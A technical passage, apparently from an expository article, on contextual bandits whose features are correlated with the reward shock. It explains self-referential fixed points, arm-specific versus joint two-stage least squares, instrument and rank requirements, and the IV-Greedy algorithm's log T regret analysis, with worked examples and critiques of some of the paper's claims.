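where τ grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* presents this approach, which the economists Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent applied in 1989 to people whose forecasts affect the economy they are forecasting. If the slope of F at a fixed point is below 1, a small deviation shrinks. If it is above 1, the deviation grows.

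Here F'(a) = 80/a² − 200/a³, which gives −5 at a = 2, 1.6 at a = 5 and 0.6 at a = 10. An estimate slightly below 5 tends to fall towards 2, and one slightly above 5 tends to rise towards 10. Early luck can therefore determine whether a run's estimate ends up near 2 or 10. This argument is heuristic because the theorems QuantEcon presents assume a single fixed point and require the estimates to stay within suitable bounds.

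The result also depends on how the learner updates. If a company retrains its model on large enough batches and discards the old data each time, the estimate jumps from a to F(a), and a fixed point is stable only if the slope of F there is between −1 and 1. The fixed point at 2 does not meet this condition. Starting from 2.1, the next two estimates are about 1.6 and 6.4, and later ones climb towards 10. Keeping the old data makes the steps smaller and prevents this overshooting.

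Li and colleagues suggest that several stable outcomes may help explain why similar companies adopt different practices and continue to perform differently. Two companies could face the same customers and use the same algorithm but still settle on different rules, each supported by its own sales data.

### The cost of each estimate

When a is below 15, the cutoff 1/a is too high. The learner then chooses the safe arm for v between 1/15 and 1/a, losing 15v − 1 each time. Since v is uniform, the average loss per round is the integral of 15v − 1 over that range:

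7.5(1/a − 1/15)².

The same formula applies when a is above 15 and the learner chooses the risky arm too often.

| Long-run estimate | Cutoff | Slope of F | Rounds with the wrong arm | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | −5 | 43% | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 1.6 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.6 | 3.3% | 0.008 |
| 17 (OLS on all rounds) | 0.059 | not a fixed point | 0.8% | 0.0005 |

The best policy earns about 7.53 per round. A learner at 2 loses almost a fifth of that, while one at 10 loses about a tenth of one percent. Regret grows linearly in both cases, but over a million rounds it totals about 1.4 million at 2 and 8,300 at 10. A company therefore cannot judge from the growth rate of regret alone whether the problem is worth fixing.

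The size of the coefficient error is also a poor guide to how much it affects the learner's choices. The estimate of 10 is a third below the true value, but the learner uses it only to compare the risky arm with a safe arm worth 1. The estimate and the true value lead to different choices only when v is between 0.067 and 0.1. The error would matter much more to an analyst who wanted the coefficient itself.

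### Any number of fixed points

The example has three fixed points because the shock is a cubic. Li and colleagues generalise this in Proposition 1. For any finite list of values, they construct a shock that makes exactly those values the fixed points. With n values, the shock is a polynomial of degree n in v plus normal noise, and the condition becomes a polynomial equation of degree n in a. Matching its coefficients to those of a polynomial with the desired roots determines the shock's coefficients one at a time, starting with the highest power.

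The proposition allows any real numbers, but its proof requires c/r to lie between 0 and 1 for each desired root r. If c is positive, every root must therefore be larger than c. An estimate below c would put the cutoff above 1, so the learner would never choose the risky arm.

Some of these fixed points are unlikely outcomes because they are unstable. For very large a, F(a) approaches the OLS limit on all rounds and so lies below a. If the fixed points are distinct, the curve of F crosses the 45-degree line in alternating directions as a decreases, so the largest fixed point is stable, the next is unstable, and so on. A designer who wants n stable fixed points can place an unstable one between each neighbouring pair, for a total of 2n − 1, so the number of possible long-run estimates still has no limit.

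This result shows that a learner can end up with almost any estimate, whatever the true coefficient is, but not that such shocks are common. High-degree polynomials can bend sharply between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues do not estimate the shock's shape in any real application.

### The discarded intercept

The example also relies on the learner using its regression in an unusual way. The learner estimates a as covariance divided by variance, which is the slope of a line fitted with an intercept, but then discards the intercept and values the risky arm at av. When a = 2, the line fitted to rounds with v above 0.5 is about 9.56 + 2v, which predicts a reward of about 10.6 for the risky arm at v = 0.5. The learner values the arm at only 1 there, so it treats it as no better than the safe arm.

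One can repeat the fixed-point calculation for a learner who uses the regression more consistently:

- A learner who uses the whole fitted line has only one fixed point, with a cutoff of about 0.03 and a loss of about 0.01 per round.
- A learner who fits a line through the origin, which matches the model's αv, also has only one. The estimate is about 15.6 and the loss is about 0.00004 per round.

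Both learners are still biased, but neither has a fixed point like the one at 2. The large losses in the example therefore come from combining a nonlinear shock with a learner that uses the slope but ignores the intercept.

The learner could also check the safe arm's rewards. At a = 10, it chooses the safe arm only when v is below 0.1, where the average shock is −9.25. The safe arm's observed rewards then average −8.25 instead of the 1 the learner assumes, which would clearly indicate that the shock is related to the choice of arm. The check is much weaker at a = 2, where the observed average is about 1.19 and the loss is far greater.

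Feedback can still occur when the learner uses an intercept. In the earlier two-arm example with an average shock of v² − 1/3, the learner estimates both arms with intercepts, yet the completely reversed rule is a fixed point, as is the correct one. The slope test, applied to the cutoff between the arms, gives 4/3 for the reversed rule and 4/9 for the correct one. The reversed rule is therefore unstable, but deviations from it grow only like the cube root of the number of rounds, so it can persist for a long time before the learner drifts towards using a single arm everywhere, which still loses 1/4 per round.

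### Why random arms do not remove the bias

The usual remedy for a bandit stuck on a wrong policy is more exploration, which works when the problem is missing data. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies such failures without confounding. A decoy is a wrong reward model that ranks a suboptimal arm as best but correctly predicts that arm's reward. A greedy learner may adopt the decoy after unlucky early rewards. It then keeps choosing that arm, where its predictions are correct, and never tries the better arm, which would reveal the mistake. The paper proves that, in finite problems, greedy achieves sublinear regret for any starting data if no decoy exists, and otherwise has a positive probability of getting stuck permanently.

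In this example, the learner at 2 or 10 already chooses the risky arm in at least half the rounds. Li and colleagues give two reasons why adding random choices does not correct the coefficient. First, random choices do not remove the correlation between v and ε, so even a regression on the random rounds alone converges to 17. Second, also using the rounds in which the learner chose the arm deliberately brings back the spillover.

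Random choices can still change the outcome. Suppose the learner flips a coin to choose the arm in 10% of rounds, is greedy in the rest, and uses all the risky arm's rounds in its regression. The fixed-point equation then has a single solution, at about 11, because a few observations at low v, where the average shock is strongly negative, are enough to eliminate the fixed point at 2. The estimate is still well below 15, and the random choices reduce the reward by about 0.33 per round, which is much less than the loss at 2 but about 40 times the loss at 10. To achieve sublinear regret, the learner would have to reduce the share of random rounds towards zero, and the three original fixed points would then return. Early random choices might at least steer the learner towards 10.

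The exploration built into a UCB policy does not correct the coefficients either. Li and colleagues ran an OLS-based UCB policy on a different problem, with two unknown arms, 1,000 times for 20,000 rounds each. One arm's true coefficient on the endogenous feature was 4, and the policy overestimated it by about 0.68 on average. None of the policy's 95% confidence intervals for that coefficient contained the true value.

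### Exploration before the context is drawn

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exploration by when the randomness enters. Ex-post exploration, which is what bandit researchers usually mean by exploration, randomises the arm after a user with given features has arrived. Ex-ante exploration changes how the features arise, before the learner chooses an arm.

Suppose a shop's algorithm decides which banner to show, using a visitor's recent spending as one of its features. Visitors who are keen on the shop's products may both spend more and click more. Keenness would still affect both spending and clicks if the shop chose banners at random. But if the shop sends discount vouchers to randomly chosen customers some weeks earlier, some of the variation in spending will be unrelated to keenness. The voucher is then an instrument, provided it affects clicks only through past spending. A voucher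 that also made customers feel better about the shop, and so more likely to click, would fail this condition.

The learner does not have to create this variation itself. A naturally occurring instrument, such as the cost of raw materials in the food-price example, can also provide it. This matters for features that no one can randomise, such as a reader's age, although a suitable instrument may be hard to find for them.

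Exploration that varies the features makes it possible to separate their effect from that of the shock, and exploration that varies the arms provides data on every arm. Li and colleagues propose an algorithm, IV-Greedy, that uses both. It has instruments throughout and chooses arms at random in an initial phase. They leave open how best to carry out ex-ante exploration and how it interacts with the usual kind.

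## Estimating the arms separately or jointly

At the end of its random phase, IV-Greedy runs 2SLS separately on each arm's rounds. Later, when it picks arms by their estimated rewards, it runs one instrumental regression on all the rounds since that phase. It has to switch because the separate regressions require arms to be chosen at random, while the single regression requires the choice of arm to depend on the features.

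### Two ways to run the regression

For arm-specific 2SLS, let Vᵢ, Zᵢ and Rᵢ hold the features, instruments and rewards from the rounds in which the algorithm chose arm i. The estimate is

α̂ᵢ = (Vᵢ'PᵢVᵢ)⁻¹ Vᵢ'PᵢRᵢ, where Pᵢ = Zᵢ(Zᵢ'Zᵢ)⁻¹Zᵢ'.

Joint 2SLS first puts all the arms into one equation. With p features, define the longer vector

ṽₜ = ( I(aₜ = 1)vₜ, …, I(aₜ = K)vₜ ),

where I(aₜ = i) is 1 if the algorithm chose arm i and 0 otherwise. This vector has Kp entries, all zero except those for the chosen arm. If α stacks the coefficients of all K arms, the reward is Rₜ = ṽₜ'α + εₜ in every round. With Ṽ, Z and R now covering all rounds, the estimate is

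α̂ = (Ṽ'PṼ)⁻¹ Ṽ'PR, where P = Z(Z'Z)⁻¹Z'.

Pooling the arms would not change the OLS estimates, because only the chosen arm's block of ṽ is nonzero in each round, so one regression on ṽ gives the same coefficients as K separate ones. The two versions of 2SLS differ in the first stage. The arm-specific version predicts the features within one arm's rounds, while the joint version predicts the product I(a = i)v over all rounds, including those where it is zero. If the learner also multiplied the instruments by the arm indicators, joint 2SLS would give the same estimates as the arm-specific version, so its advantage comes from leaving the arm out of the instruments.

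Arm-specific 2SLS is valid if E[zε | arm i] = 0, where z is the vector of instruments, including the constant, and ε is the shock. When the algorithm picks arms by coin flip, each arm's rounds are a random sample of all rounds, so the condition follows from E[zε] = 0. It also holds if the choice depends only on the instruments, provided the average shock is zero at every value of z. It generally fails if the choice depends on an endogenous feature, because the choice of arm is then correlated with the shock.

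### The four-case example with selected rounds

In the four-case example, d = 2z + u, R = d + u, and the true slope is 1. Suppose the algorithm chooses this arm only when d ≥ 0. The case with z = 0 and u = −1 drops out, which leaves three equally likely cases.

| Instrument z | Values of d that remain | Average d | Average shock | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

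The same ratio as before now gives an instrumental estimate of

(2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0.

Correcting for endogeneity arm by arm doubles the size of the error here. The corrected estimate is too low by 1, while the OLS slope from the same rounds is too high by 0.5. The average reward is 1 at d = 1 and 4 at d = 3, so the OLS slope is still 1.5.

The instrument fails because a round with z = 0 has d ≥ 0 only if u is positive, while a round with z = 1 always does. Among the selected rounds, the shock therefore tends to be higher when z is low. The average shock in these rounds is 1/3, so the entry of E[zε | arm i] for the constant is no longer zero. OLS does not have this additional error because the rule selects on d alone and the average shock is linear in d.

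The error can also change the algorithm's choices. Suppose the algorithm uses a second arm when d = −1, and this arm's reward is just the shared shock. Its structural value is then 0, but its observed rewards average −1. The arm-specific 2SLS line for the first arm is flat at 2, so a greedy learner would switch to the first arm at d = −1 and lose 1 in each such round. OLS predicts −2 for the first arm there, so a learner using OLS would correctly stay with the second arm.

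This problem can also arise in epidemiological studies whose participants are not a random sample. Hughes, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias When Estimating Average Treatment Effects Using One-sample Instrumental Variable Analysis*, simulated 3,000 datasets of 20,000 people and kept about 60% of the people in each. Selecting people at random or by the instrument alone did not cause bias. Selecting them by the exposure, which plays the role of the endogenous feature, biased 2SLS, although such selection does not bias an ordinary regression. They add that selection bias in the instrumental variable estimate can exceed the confounding bias that the instrument was meant to remove.

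Hughes and colleagues also give an example from UK Biobank, a health study that only 5.5% of those invited joined. More educated people were more likely to take part. To estimate how staying in school until 16 affects smoking, they used as their instrument a reform that raised the school leaving age. The unweighted 2SLS estimate of the effect on current smoking was +1.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.0). After they weighted people by the inverse of their estimated probability of taking part, the estimate was −4.5 points (−6.6 to −2.4). The same weights did not change the ordinary regression estimate.

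When a bandit randomises, its arm probabilities are known exactly, and weighting each arm's rounds in this way restores E[zε] = 0. But a greedy policy gives an arm probability zero in many contexts. In the four-case example, weighting cannot recover a case that never occurs in the first arm's rounds.

In their two-arm simulation, Li and colleagues compared a greedy policy that uses arm-specific 2SLS with the OLS-based UCB policy described earlier. Arm-specific 2SLS had the larger average bias on four of the six coefficients, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true values only 0.3% of the time. The difference may not be due entirely to the estimator, because the policies also chose arms by different rules.

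In the 1970s, James Heckman developed an econometric method for handling selected samples, which models how the selection works and adds a correction term to the regression. Li and colleagues mention it as an alternative but note that it usually requires normal errors or some other assumption about their distribution. Less restrictive versions still usually need the errors to be identically distributed. These methods were also designed for fixed datasets, and Li and colleagues leave extending them to bandits for future work.

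### Why the joint regression works

Substituting the reward equation into the joint formula gives its error:

α̂ − α = (Ṽ'PṼ)⁻¹ Ṽ'Z(Z'Z)⁻¹ Z'ε.

The last factor, Z'ε, is the sum of zₜεₜ over all rounds and does not include the chosen arm. If every arm receives the same shock, each term has mean zero however the algorithm picks its arms, so E[zε] = 0 over all rounds is enough. The arm choices enter only through Ṽ, which determines how much information the instruments provide about each coefficient.

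The four-case example shows what pooling adds. Keep the rule that uses the first arm when d ≥ 0, and suppose the learner knows that the second arm's structural value is 0. Write the first arm's structural value as a + bd. When z = 0, the algorithm uses each arm half the time and the average reward is (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. When z = 1, it always uses the first arm, the average of d is 2 and the average reward is 2. Since the shock averages zero at both values of z,

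(0 + a + b)/2 = 0.5 and a + 2b = 2.

The solution is a = 0 and b = 1, the true values. The second arm's reward of −1 supplies the negative shock that was missing from the first arm's rounds.

Joint 2SLS works here only because the second arm receives the shock too. If the second arm's reward were exactly 0, the average reward at z = 0 would be 1. The equations would then give a = 2 and b = 0, the same wrong line as arm-specific 2SLS. Joint 2SLS therefore depends on the assumption in Li and colleagues' model that the arms share the shock. Measurement error usually violates this assumption because it makes the shock specific to each arm.

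The order of the steps also matters. Joint 2SLS multiplies the features by the arm indicator and then predicts the product from the instruments. A programmer might instead predict the features first and then multiply the predictions by the indicator. In the four-case example with the known second arm, this shortcut regresses R on I and 2zI, where I is 1 if the algorithm chose the first arm, and again gives a slope of 0. The shortcut fails because the indicator is itself endogenous and is never replaced with a prediction.

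*Inconsistency of 2SLS estimators in threshold regression with endogeneity* (Yu, 2013) studies this mistake in threshold regression, where a variable such as years of schooling splits the sample at an unknown cutoff and each side has its own coefficients. If the splitting variable is endogenous, predicting only the regressors does not give a consistent estimate of the cutoff. Replacing the splitting variable with its prediction does not work in general either. In one of Yu's examples, the estimate is about 0.36 when the true cutoff is 0.5. *Threshold Regression with a Nearly Integrated Threshold Variable* (2026) describes an exception, in which the splitting variable drifts almost like a random walk and the endogenous parts cancel. The bandit problem is easier in one respect, because the cutoff is known and only the coefficients have to be estimated.

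Yu and Phillips (2016), in *Threshold Regression with Endogeneity*, write the two sides of the cutoff as one equation, as joint 2SLS does for two arms. They show that the differences between the two sets of coefficients can be estimated without instruments. If the average shock changes smoothly with the features, it is almost the same just above and just below the cutoff, so a jump in the outcome there must come from a difference in the coefficients. With instruments, the estimates of these differences converge faster, and estimating the coefficients on each side requires instruments.

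The same reasoning gives a simple way to check a bandit's rule when the arms share a smoothly varying shock. Under the optimal policy, two arms are equally good where the algorithm switches between them, so the average reward should not jump there. If readers just above the news site's age cutoff of 60 click clearly more than readers just below it, the sports article is better at 60 and the site should lower the cutoff.

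### How many instruments the joint regression needs

Joint 2SLS has K times as many regressors as an arm-specific regression, and it needs at least as many instruments as regressors. Li and colleagues count them by writing the first arm as a baseline:

R = v'α₁ + I(a = 2)v'(α₂ − α₁) + … + I(a = K)v'(α_K − α₁) + ε.

Of the p features, let ℓ be exogenous, including the constant, and m endogenous, so that p = ℓ + m. The first term contains m endogenous regressors. Each of the other K − 1 terms contains p, because the arm indicator is endogenous and makes its product with any feature endogenous too. The total number of endogenous regressors is

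m + (K − 1)p = Kp − ℓ.

The learner needs at least Kp instruments in total. The ℓ exogenous features serve as their own instruments, so the learner needs at least Kp − ℓ more. If the arms were chosen at random, m additional instruments would be enough, because 2SLS could be run separately for each arm using the same instruments.

The number of instruments required grows quickly. For a site with 20 articles and 10 features, one of them endogenous, arm-specific 2SLS on random rounds needs one additional instrument, while joint 2SLS needs 191. Of these, 20 are for the endogenous feature and 171 are for the exogenous features, which become endogenous when multiplied by an indicator of the chosen arm.

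In *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression*, Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis (2025) study settings with more endogenous variables than instruments. Researchers often compress the variables into a few summaries first, but ignoring the instruments at this step can leave out relevant variation and cause substantial omitted-variable bias. Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis propose using the instruments to construct the summaries. In a bandit, one could reduce the number of endogenous variables more directly by assuming that some coefficients are the same for all arms, if that is plausible.

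### Making instruments from thresholds and interactions

Few applications offer dozens of separate instruments, so Li and colleagues construct additional ones from those they have. Their simulation has two arms and three features: a constant, an exogenous x and an endogenous d. It therefore needs 2 × 3 = 6 instruments, or four besides the constant and x. There is only one original instrument, z, and they turn it into a list of nine:

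- the constant and x;
- z itself;
- three threshold indicators, I(x ≥ 1), I(x ≥ 1.5) and I(z ≥ 2);
- each of these three indicators multiplied by z.

Thresholds are useful because the optimal choice is a threshold rule. The structural values are 1 + 4x + 4d for the first arm and 8 + 2x + 2d for the second, so the first arm is better when x + d > 3.5. The feature d rises with both x and z, so a high value of either makes the first arm more likely to be chosen, and the effect of z on that choice depends on x. Indicators and interactions capture some of this pattern, which linear terms in x and z alone could not.

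Constructed instruments need a stronger assumption. For z itself, E[zε] = 0 is enough, together with a zero average shock. For functions of x and z in general, Li and colleagues require

E[ε | x, z] = 0,

which means that the average shock is zero at every combination of x and z. For example, let z be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the average shock be +1, −2 and +1 at these values. The overall average is zero, and so is the average of zε. Yet the shock averages +1 when z = 2, so I(z ≥ 2) is not a valid instrument.

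If a company randomises z, as with the discount vouchers, the stronger condition is as credible as the weaker one. A naturally occurring instrument, such as the cost of raw materials, needs more justification because any curved relationship between the instrument and the shock would violate the stronger condition. The condition also applies to x. Age, for example, could be uncorrelated with the shock and still violate the condition if both the youngest and the oldest readers click more than a straight line predicts.

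Transforming variables cannot create variation that they lack. In the four-case example, two arms and the features (1, d) require four instruments. Any function of a binary z is a combination of the constant and z, so only two independent instruments are available, including the constant. Adding a binary exogenous feature would still leave too few, because it would allow up to four independent instruments, one for each combination of the two variables, but raise the requirement to six.

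Assuming that the second arm's value is an unknown constant c still leaves three unknowns and two equations:

(c + a + b)/2 = 0.5 and a + 2b = 2.

The true values, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, satisfy both conditions, but so do the arm-specific estimates, a = 2, b = 0 and c = −1. Joint 2SLS with one binary instrument therefore does not identify the true values.

A third value of the instrument resolves the ambiguity. If z can also be 2, then in those rounds d is 3 or 5 and the average reward is 4, which adds the equation a + 4b = 4. Together with a + 2b = 2, this gives b = 1 and a = 0, and the first equation then gives c = 0. In 2SLS, the third instrument is the threshold indicator I(z ≥ 2).

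### The rank condition

Having enough instruments does not guarantee that they carry enough information. Let a* be the optimal arm for the current features, and let v* be the vector ṽ that results from choosing it. Li and colleagues require the matrix

Σ*vz = E[v*z']

to have full rank, which here means that its Kp rows are linearly independent. They also require that no instrument is an exact combination of the others. The rank condition says that the instruments must predict the Kp products of features and arm indicators in Kp different ways. It refers to the optimal policy because a successful algorithm will eventually generate almost all its data under that policy.

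Choosing arms at random violates this condition. If the algorithm picks each of K arms with probability 1/K, regardless of the features, the instruments predict the same value for every arm's block, 1/K times the predicted features. The blocks are perfectly collinear, so joint 2SLS cannot estimate their coefficients separately. Arm-specific 2SLS is the right method for these rounds.

The condition also fails if some arm is never optimal, because that arm's rows of the matrix are all zero. Li and colleagues write that it holds in general when no two arms have the same coefficients. This is too optimistic, because two arms can have the same slopes and different baselines, in which case one is better in every context. A news site would also violate the condition if it added an article that no group of readers prefers, unless it removed that article from the regression and stopped showing it.

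Even an arm that is sometimes optimal may be impossible to estimate fully. In the four-case example, the second arm is optimal only at d = −1, so its indicator is always proportional to the indicator multiplied by d. No instrument could then separate that arm's baseline from its slope.

Even when the condition holds, an arm that is rarely optimal is hard to estimate. If an arm is best in a share q of rounds, the entries in its rows of Σ*vz are at most of order q, while the noise in Z'ε comes from all rounds. Its standard error after t rounds is therefore at least of order 1/(q√t). OLS on the arm's own rounds uses qt observations and has a standard error of order 1/√(qt). If the arm is best in 1% of rounds, reaching a given precision takes about 100 times as many rounds with OLS as if the arm were always used, and about 10,000 times as many with joint 2SLS.

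In the simulations, joint 2SLS estimated the coefficient on d much less precisely for the first arm, which is optimal in roughly a fifth of rounds, than for the second. After 20,000 rounds, the first arm's estimate had an average bias of only −0.009, but its standard deviation across runs was 0.68, compared with 0.03 for the second arm. Arm-specific 2SLS estimated the first arm's coefficient with an average bias of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Combining bias and spread, the typical error for this coefficient was about 0.68 for joint 2SLS and 0.58 for arm-specific 2SLS. For the other five coefficients, joint 2SLS had a much smaller typical error.

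An algorithm can also create a rank problem that the optimal policy would avoid by using both arms. If unlucky early rewards lead the algorithm to abandon a good arm, that arm's share of the data shrinks towards zero and Ṽ'Z approaches a matrix without full rank. The joint estimates then become unstable, even though the instruments are valid. Tests of instrument strength can reveal weak predictions in the data collected so far, but they cannot supply the missing observations of the abandoned arm.

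## The greedy policy with instruments

IV-Greedy goes through two preparatory phases before it starts updating its estimates by joint 2SLS. These phases should give it roughly correct estimates and data on every arm. Li and colleagues prove that its regret then grows only like log T, the best rate any method can guarantee. However, their proof needs far longer preparatory phases than their simulation uses, and their argument that the second phase is necessary has a gap.

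### The three phases

The user chooses the horizon T and two switching times, T₁ and T₂. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Random phase, rounds 1 to T₁: pick each arm with probability 1/K, whatever the features are. After round T₁, run 2SLS separately on each arm's rounds.
2. Frozen phase, rounds T₁ + 1 to T₂: pick the arm with the highest estimated reward vₜ'α̂ᵢ, always using the estimates from the random phase. Record the data but do not update the estimates.
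3. Updating phase, rounds T₂ + 1 to T: pick the arm with the highest estimated reward according to the latest estimates. After each round, run joint 2SLS on all rounds since T₁ and replace the estimates for every arm.

The random phase provides a starting estimate, at the cost of some reward in each round.

Joint 2SLS does not work on data from random rounds, so the frozen phase prepares suitable data for it. If the starting estimates are good, the greedy rule chooses almost the same arms as the optimal policy would, so the data soon resemble what that policy would produce. Keeping the estimates fixed also prevents an unlucky reward in this phase from affecting the next choice.

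A more basic reason to wait before using joint 2SLS is that, with q instruments, the regression needs at least q rounds, because Z'Z is not invertible with fewer. At exactly q rounds, the first stage fits perfectly, so the predicted features equal the actual ones and 2SLS gives the same answer as OLS. 2SLS corrects for endogeneity only as the number of rounds grows well beyond q.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Li and colleagues suggest a variant that averages the starting estimate and the joint estimate in the updating phase, with weights T₁/t and 1 − T₁/t. They expect this to allow a somewhat shorter frozen phase without changing the order of the regret.

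### The regret theorem

The theorem applies to the model in which every arm receives the same shock. It also assumes that:

- the features, instruments and shock are independent from round to round and always have the same distribution;
- the shock has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution;
- there are at least Kp instruments, all uncorrelated with the shock;
- the features and instruments are bounded;
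- the joint rank condition holds under the optimal policy;
- the margin condition holds.

The first assumption excludes readers whose tastes drift and sellers who adapt their prices to the algorithm. Li and colleagues say a weaker condition on the shock's tails might still give sublinear regret, but not logarithmic regret.

Now let T₁ = C₁ log T and T₂ = (C₁ + C₂) log T. The theorem states that if the constants C₁ and C₂ are large enough, the regret of IV-Greedy is of order log T. The appendix gives an explicit bound:

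Regret(T) ≤ [ √p v̄δ̄(C₁ + C₂) + 16(K − 1)L p q³ v̄² z̄² ς² κ² ] log T + a constant.

Here v̄ and z̄ are the largest absolute values any feature and any instrument can take, and δ̄ is the largest distance between two arms' coefficient vectors. ς² measures the spread of the shock, and L comes from the margin condition. The number κ is larger when the instruments are weaker.

The first term in the brackets is the regret from the random and frozen phases, counted as if the algorithm lost the maximum amount in every round. The second is the regret from near-ties in the updating phase, and it is very sensitive to instrument strength. Instrument strength is measured by the smallest singular value of Σ\*vz, the matrix in the rank condition. The smaller this value, the closer the matrix is to losing full rank. Halving it with everything else fixed multiplies κ by 4 and the second term by 16. The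 bound also grows with the cube of the number of instruments, so adding instruments that contribute little makes the guarantee worse.

### Why accurate estimates stay accurate

The theorem is hard to prove because the estimates and the data depend on each other. Today's estimates determine which arms the algorithm chooses, these choices enter the matrix Ṽ'Z, and that matrix determines tomorrow's estimates. A bad estimate could therefore produce data that lead to more bad estimates.

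Li and colleagues rule this out by an induction over rounds:

1. Suppose all estimates so far have been within a small distance e of the true coefficients. Each arm's estimated reward is then off by at most √p v̄e, so the algorithm can choose a wrong arm only if the true gap between the arms is at most twice that.
2. By the margin condition, contexts with such a small gap are rare. Whether a context is a near-tie depends only on its features and the true coefficients, not on anything the algorithm has done. Near-ties are therefore independent from round to round, and standard probability bounds limit how many occur.
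3. Since wrong choices happen only at near-ties, they are rare too. The average product of the chosen arm's features and the instruments therefore stays close to Σ\*vz, its value under the optimal policy.
4. As long as this average is close to Σ\*vz, joint 2SLS is stable. Its error is at most κ times the size of the average of zε, which is of order √(log T/(t − T₁)) or smaller with high probability. The next estimate is therefore accurate as well, and the argument repeats.

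The important step is the second, which counts near-ties instead of the algorithm's mistakes. The mistakes are hard to analyse because they depend on the algorithm's whole history, while the near-ties do not. Li and colleagues call the method a zig-zag induction because it alternates between the accuracy of the feature-instrument matrix and the accuracy of the coefficients.

The probability that the chain breaks in any one round is of order 1/T², so the probability that it ever breaks is of order 1/T. With two arms, three features and nine instruments, as in the paper's simulation, the bound is 289/T. A break adds at most a fixed amount of regret in each of T rounds, so it contributes at most a constant to expected regret. While the chain holds, expected regret in round t is of order 1/(t − T₁), as in the exogenous case, and the sum over rounds is of order log T.

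The proof also shows why the preparatory phases must grow with log T. A random phase of C₁ log T rounds keeps the estimation error below a threshold proportional to 1/√C₁, with a probability of failure that falls like 1/T². The threshold does not depend on T, so the starting estimates need not be more accurate when the horizon is longer. The random phase must still be longer to make a bad start less likely, because a bad start would add more regret over a longer horizon.

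### A frozen phase of fixed length

According to Proposition 2 in the same paper, if the frozen phase has a fixed length regardless of the horizon T, then with two arms and a large enough T, one arm's estimate has a positive probability of never converging, which leaves the algorithm with a suboptimal policy and linear regret. If this probability does not shrink as T grows, expected regret is linear too.

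This happens because a short frozen phase can contain a very bad draw. Suppose arm 1 receives an extremely negative shock in the first round of the phase and the remaining shocks are small. Joint 2SLS then starts with an estimate for arm 1 that is far too low in every context. The algorithm chooses arm 2 from then on and, according to Li and colleagues, never corrects the mistake.

However, their proof does not establish this result. The argument requires arm 1 to go unused forever while its estimate stays too low. But the proof bounds the probability of events in which the estimated coefficients of both arms are close to their true values and the feature-instrument matrix is close to Σ\*vz, which includes both arms. These conditions contradict what the argument requires.

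The explanation itself suits arm-specific regression better than joint 2SLS. An arm-specific estimate stays the same while its arm goes unused, but a joint estimate keeps changing because it uses the shocks from every round. For example, let arm 2 be worth a known zero and arm 1 be worth av, with a and v positive, and let there be a single instrument z. The error of the joint estimate is

â − a = Σ zₜεₜ / Σ zₜvₜ,

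where the upper sum covers all rounds since T₁ and the lower sum covers only those in which the algorithm chose arm 1.

If the algorithm abandons arm 1, the lower sum stops changing while the upper sum continues as a random walk. A random walk eventually crosses any level, so at some point â becomes positive and the algorithm tries arm 1 again. The probability that arm 1 is still unused after t rounds falls only like 1/√t, so the expected number of rounds lost in one such spell is of order √T. In this example, a bad draw can therefore prevent the algorithm from achieving the logarithmic rate.

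A frozen phase that grows with log T remains the safer choice because the theorem covers it. Another option is to stay greedy until a test indicates that some arm is not receiving varied enough data, then switch to a standard algorithm that explores. Bastani and colleagues propose this algorithm, Greedy-First, for exogenous features. Li and colleagues do not study a version with instruments.

### When the horizon is unknown

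IV-Greedy requires the horizon T in advance to set T₁ and T₂. Li and colleagues remark that the standard "doubling trick" removes this requirement and preserves the order of the regret. The trick is to run the algorithm with a short horizon and restart it from scratch with a longer one each time the horizon runs out.

*What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) shows that whether regret stays at order log T depends on how fast the horizons grow. If the horizon doubles each time, there are about log₂ T restarts. Total regret is then at least of order log² T when the regret of each run is at least a constant multiple of the logarithm of its length. IV-Greedy meets this condition because its random phase alone incurs that much regret in every run. The horizons must grow much faster to keep regret at order log T, for instance by squaring each time,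 as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536.

If each run's regret is the logarithm of its planned length, then over a million rounds, doubling the length each time takes 20 runs with a total regret of about 132, while squaring it takes 6 runs with a total of about 43. A single run with the right horizon would have a regret of about 14.

Restarting also throws away data. Goldenshluger and Zeevi's policy for exogenous features needs no restarts, because it schedules forced samples at prescribed times so that their number by any round t is proportional to log t. It keeps two sets of estimates, one from the forced samples alone and one from all the data. If the forced samples show a clear gap between the arms, the policy relies on them. Otherwise it uses the estimates from all the data, which are more precise. A similar schedule would protect IV-Greedy against abandoning an arm by giving it fresh observations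 of every arm, but Li and colleagues do not analyse this combination.

### Randomise-then-commit

A simpler policy is to run the random phase, estimate each arm by 2SLS and act greedily on those estimates for the rest of the horizon. Li and colleagues, who call this randomise-then-commit, say in one place that its regret is linear and in another that it is at best a fractional power of T. Which claim is right depends on the length of the random phase.

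Suppose a random round loses a on average, so that the random phase costs aT₁. The estimates then have errors of order 1/√T₁. Under the margin condition, the expected loss in each later round is therefore b/T₁ for some constant b, as it is for a policy that commits to OLS estimates. Total regret is about

aT₁ + bT/T₁,

which is smallest at T₁ = √(bT/a), where it equals 2√(abT). Regret is thus of order √T, which is indeed a fractional power. It is linear only if the random phase has a fixed length or takes up a fixed share of the horizon. The table shows the formula's values when a and b are both 1.

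| Length of random phase | Order of regret | Regret at T = 10,000 | Regret at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | T | 250 | 20,050 |
| log T | T/log T | 1,095 | 72,396 |
| √T | √T | 200 | 2,000 |
| T/10 | T | 1,010 | 100,010 |

A random phase of order log T is enough for IV-Greedy but much too short for a policy that never updates its estimates again. Li and colleagues simulated randomise-then-commit with 50 random rounds out of 20,000. Since √20,000 is about 141, a longer random phase would probably have reduced its regret.

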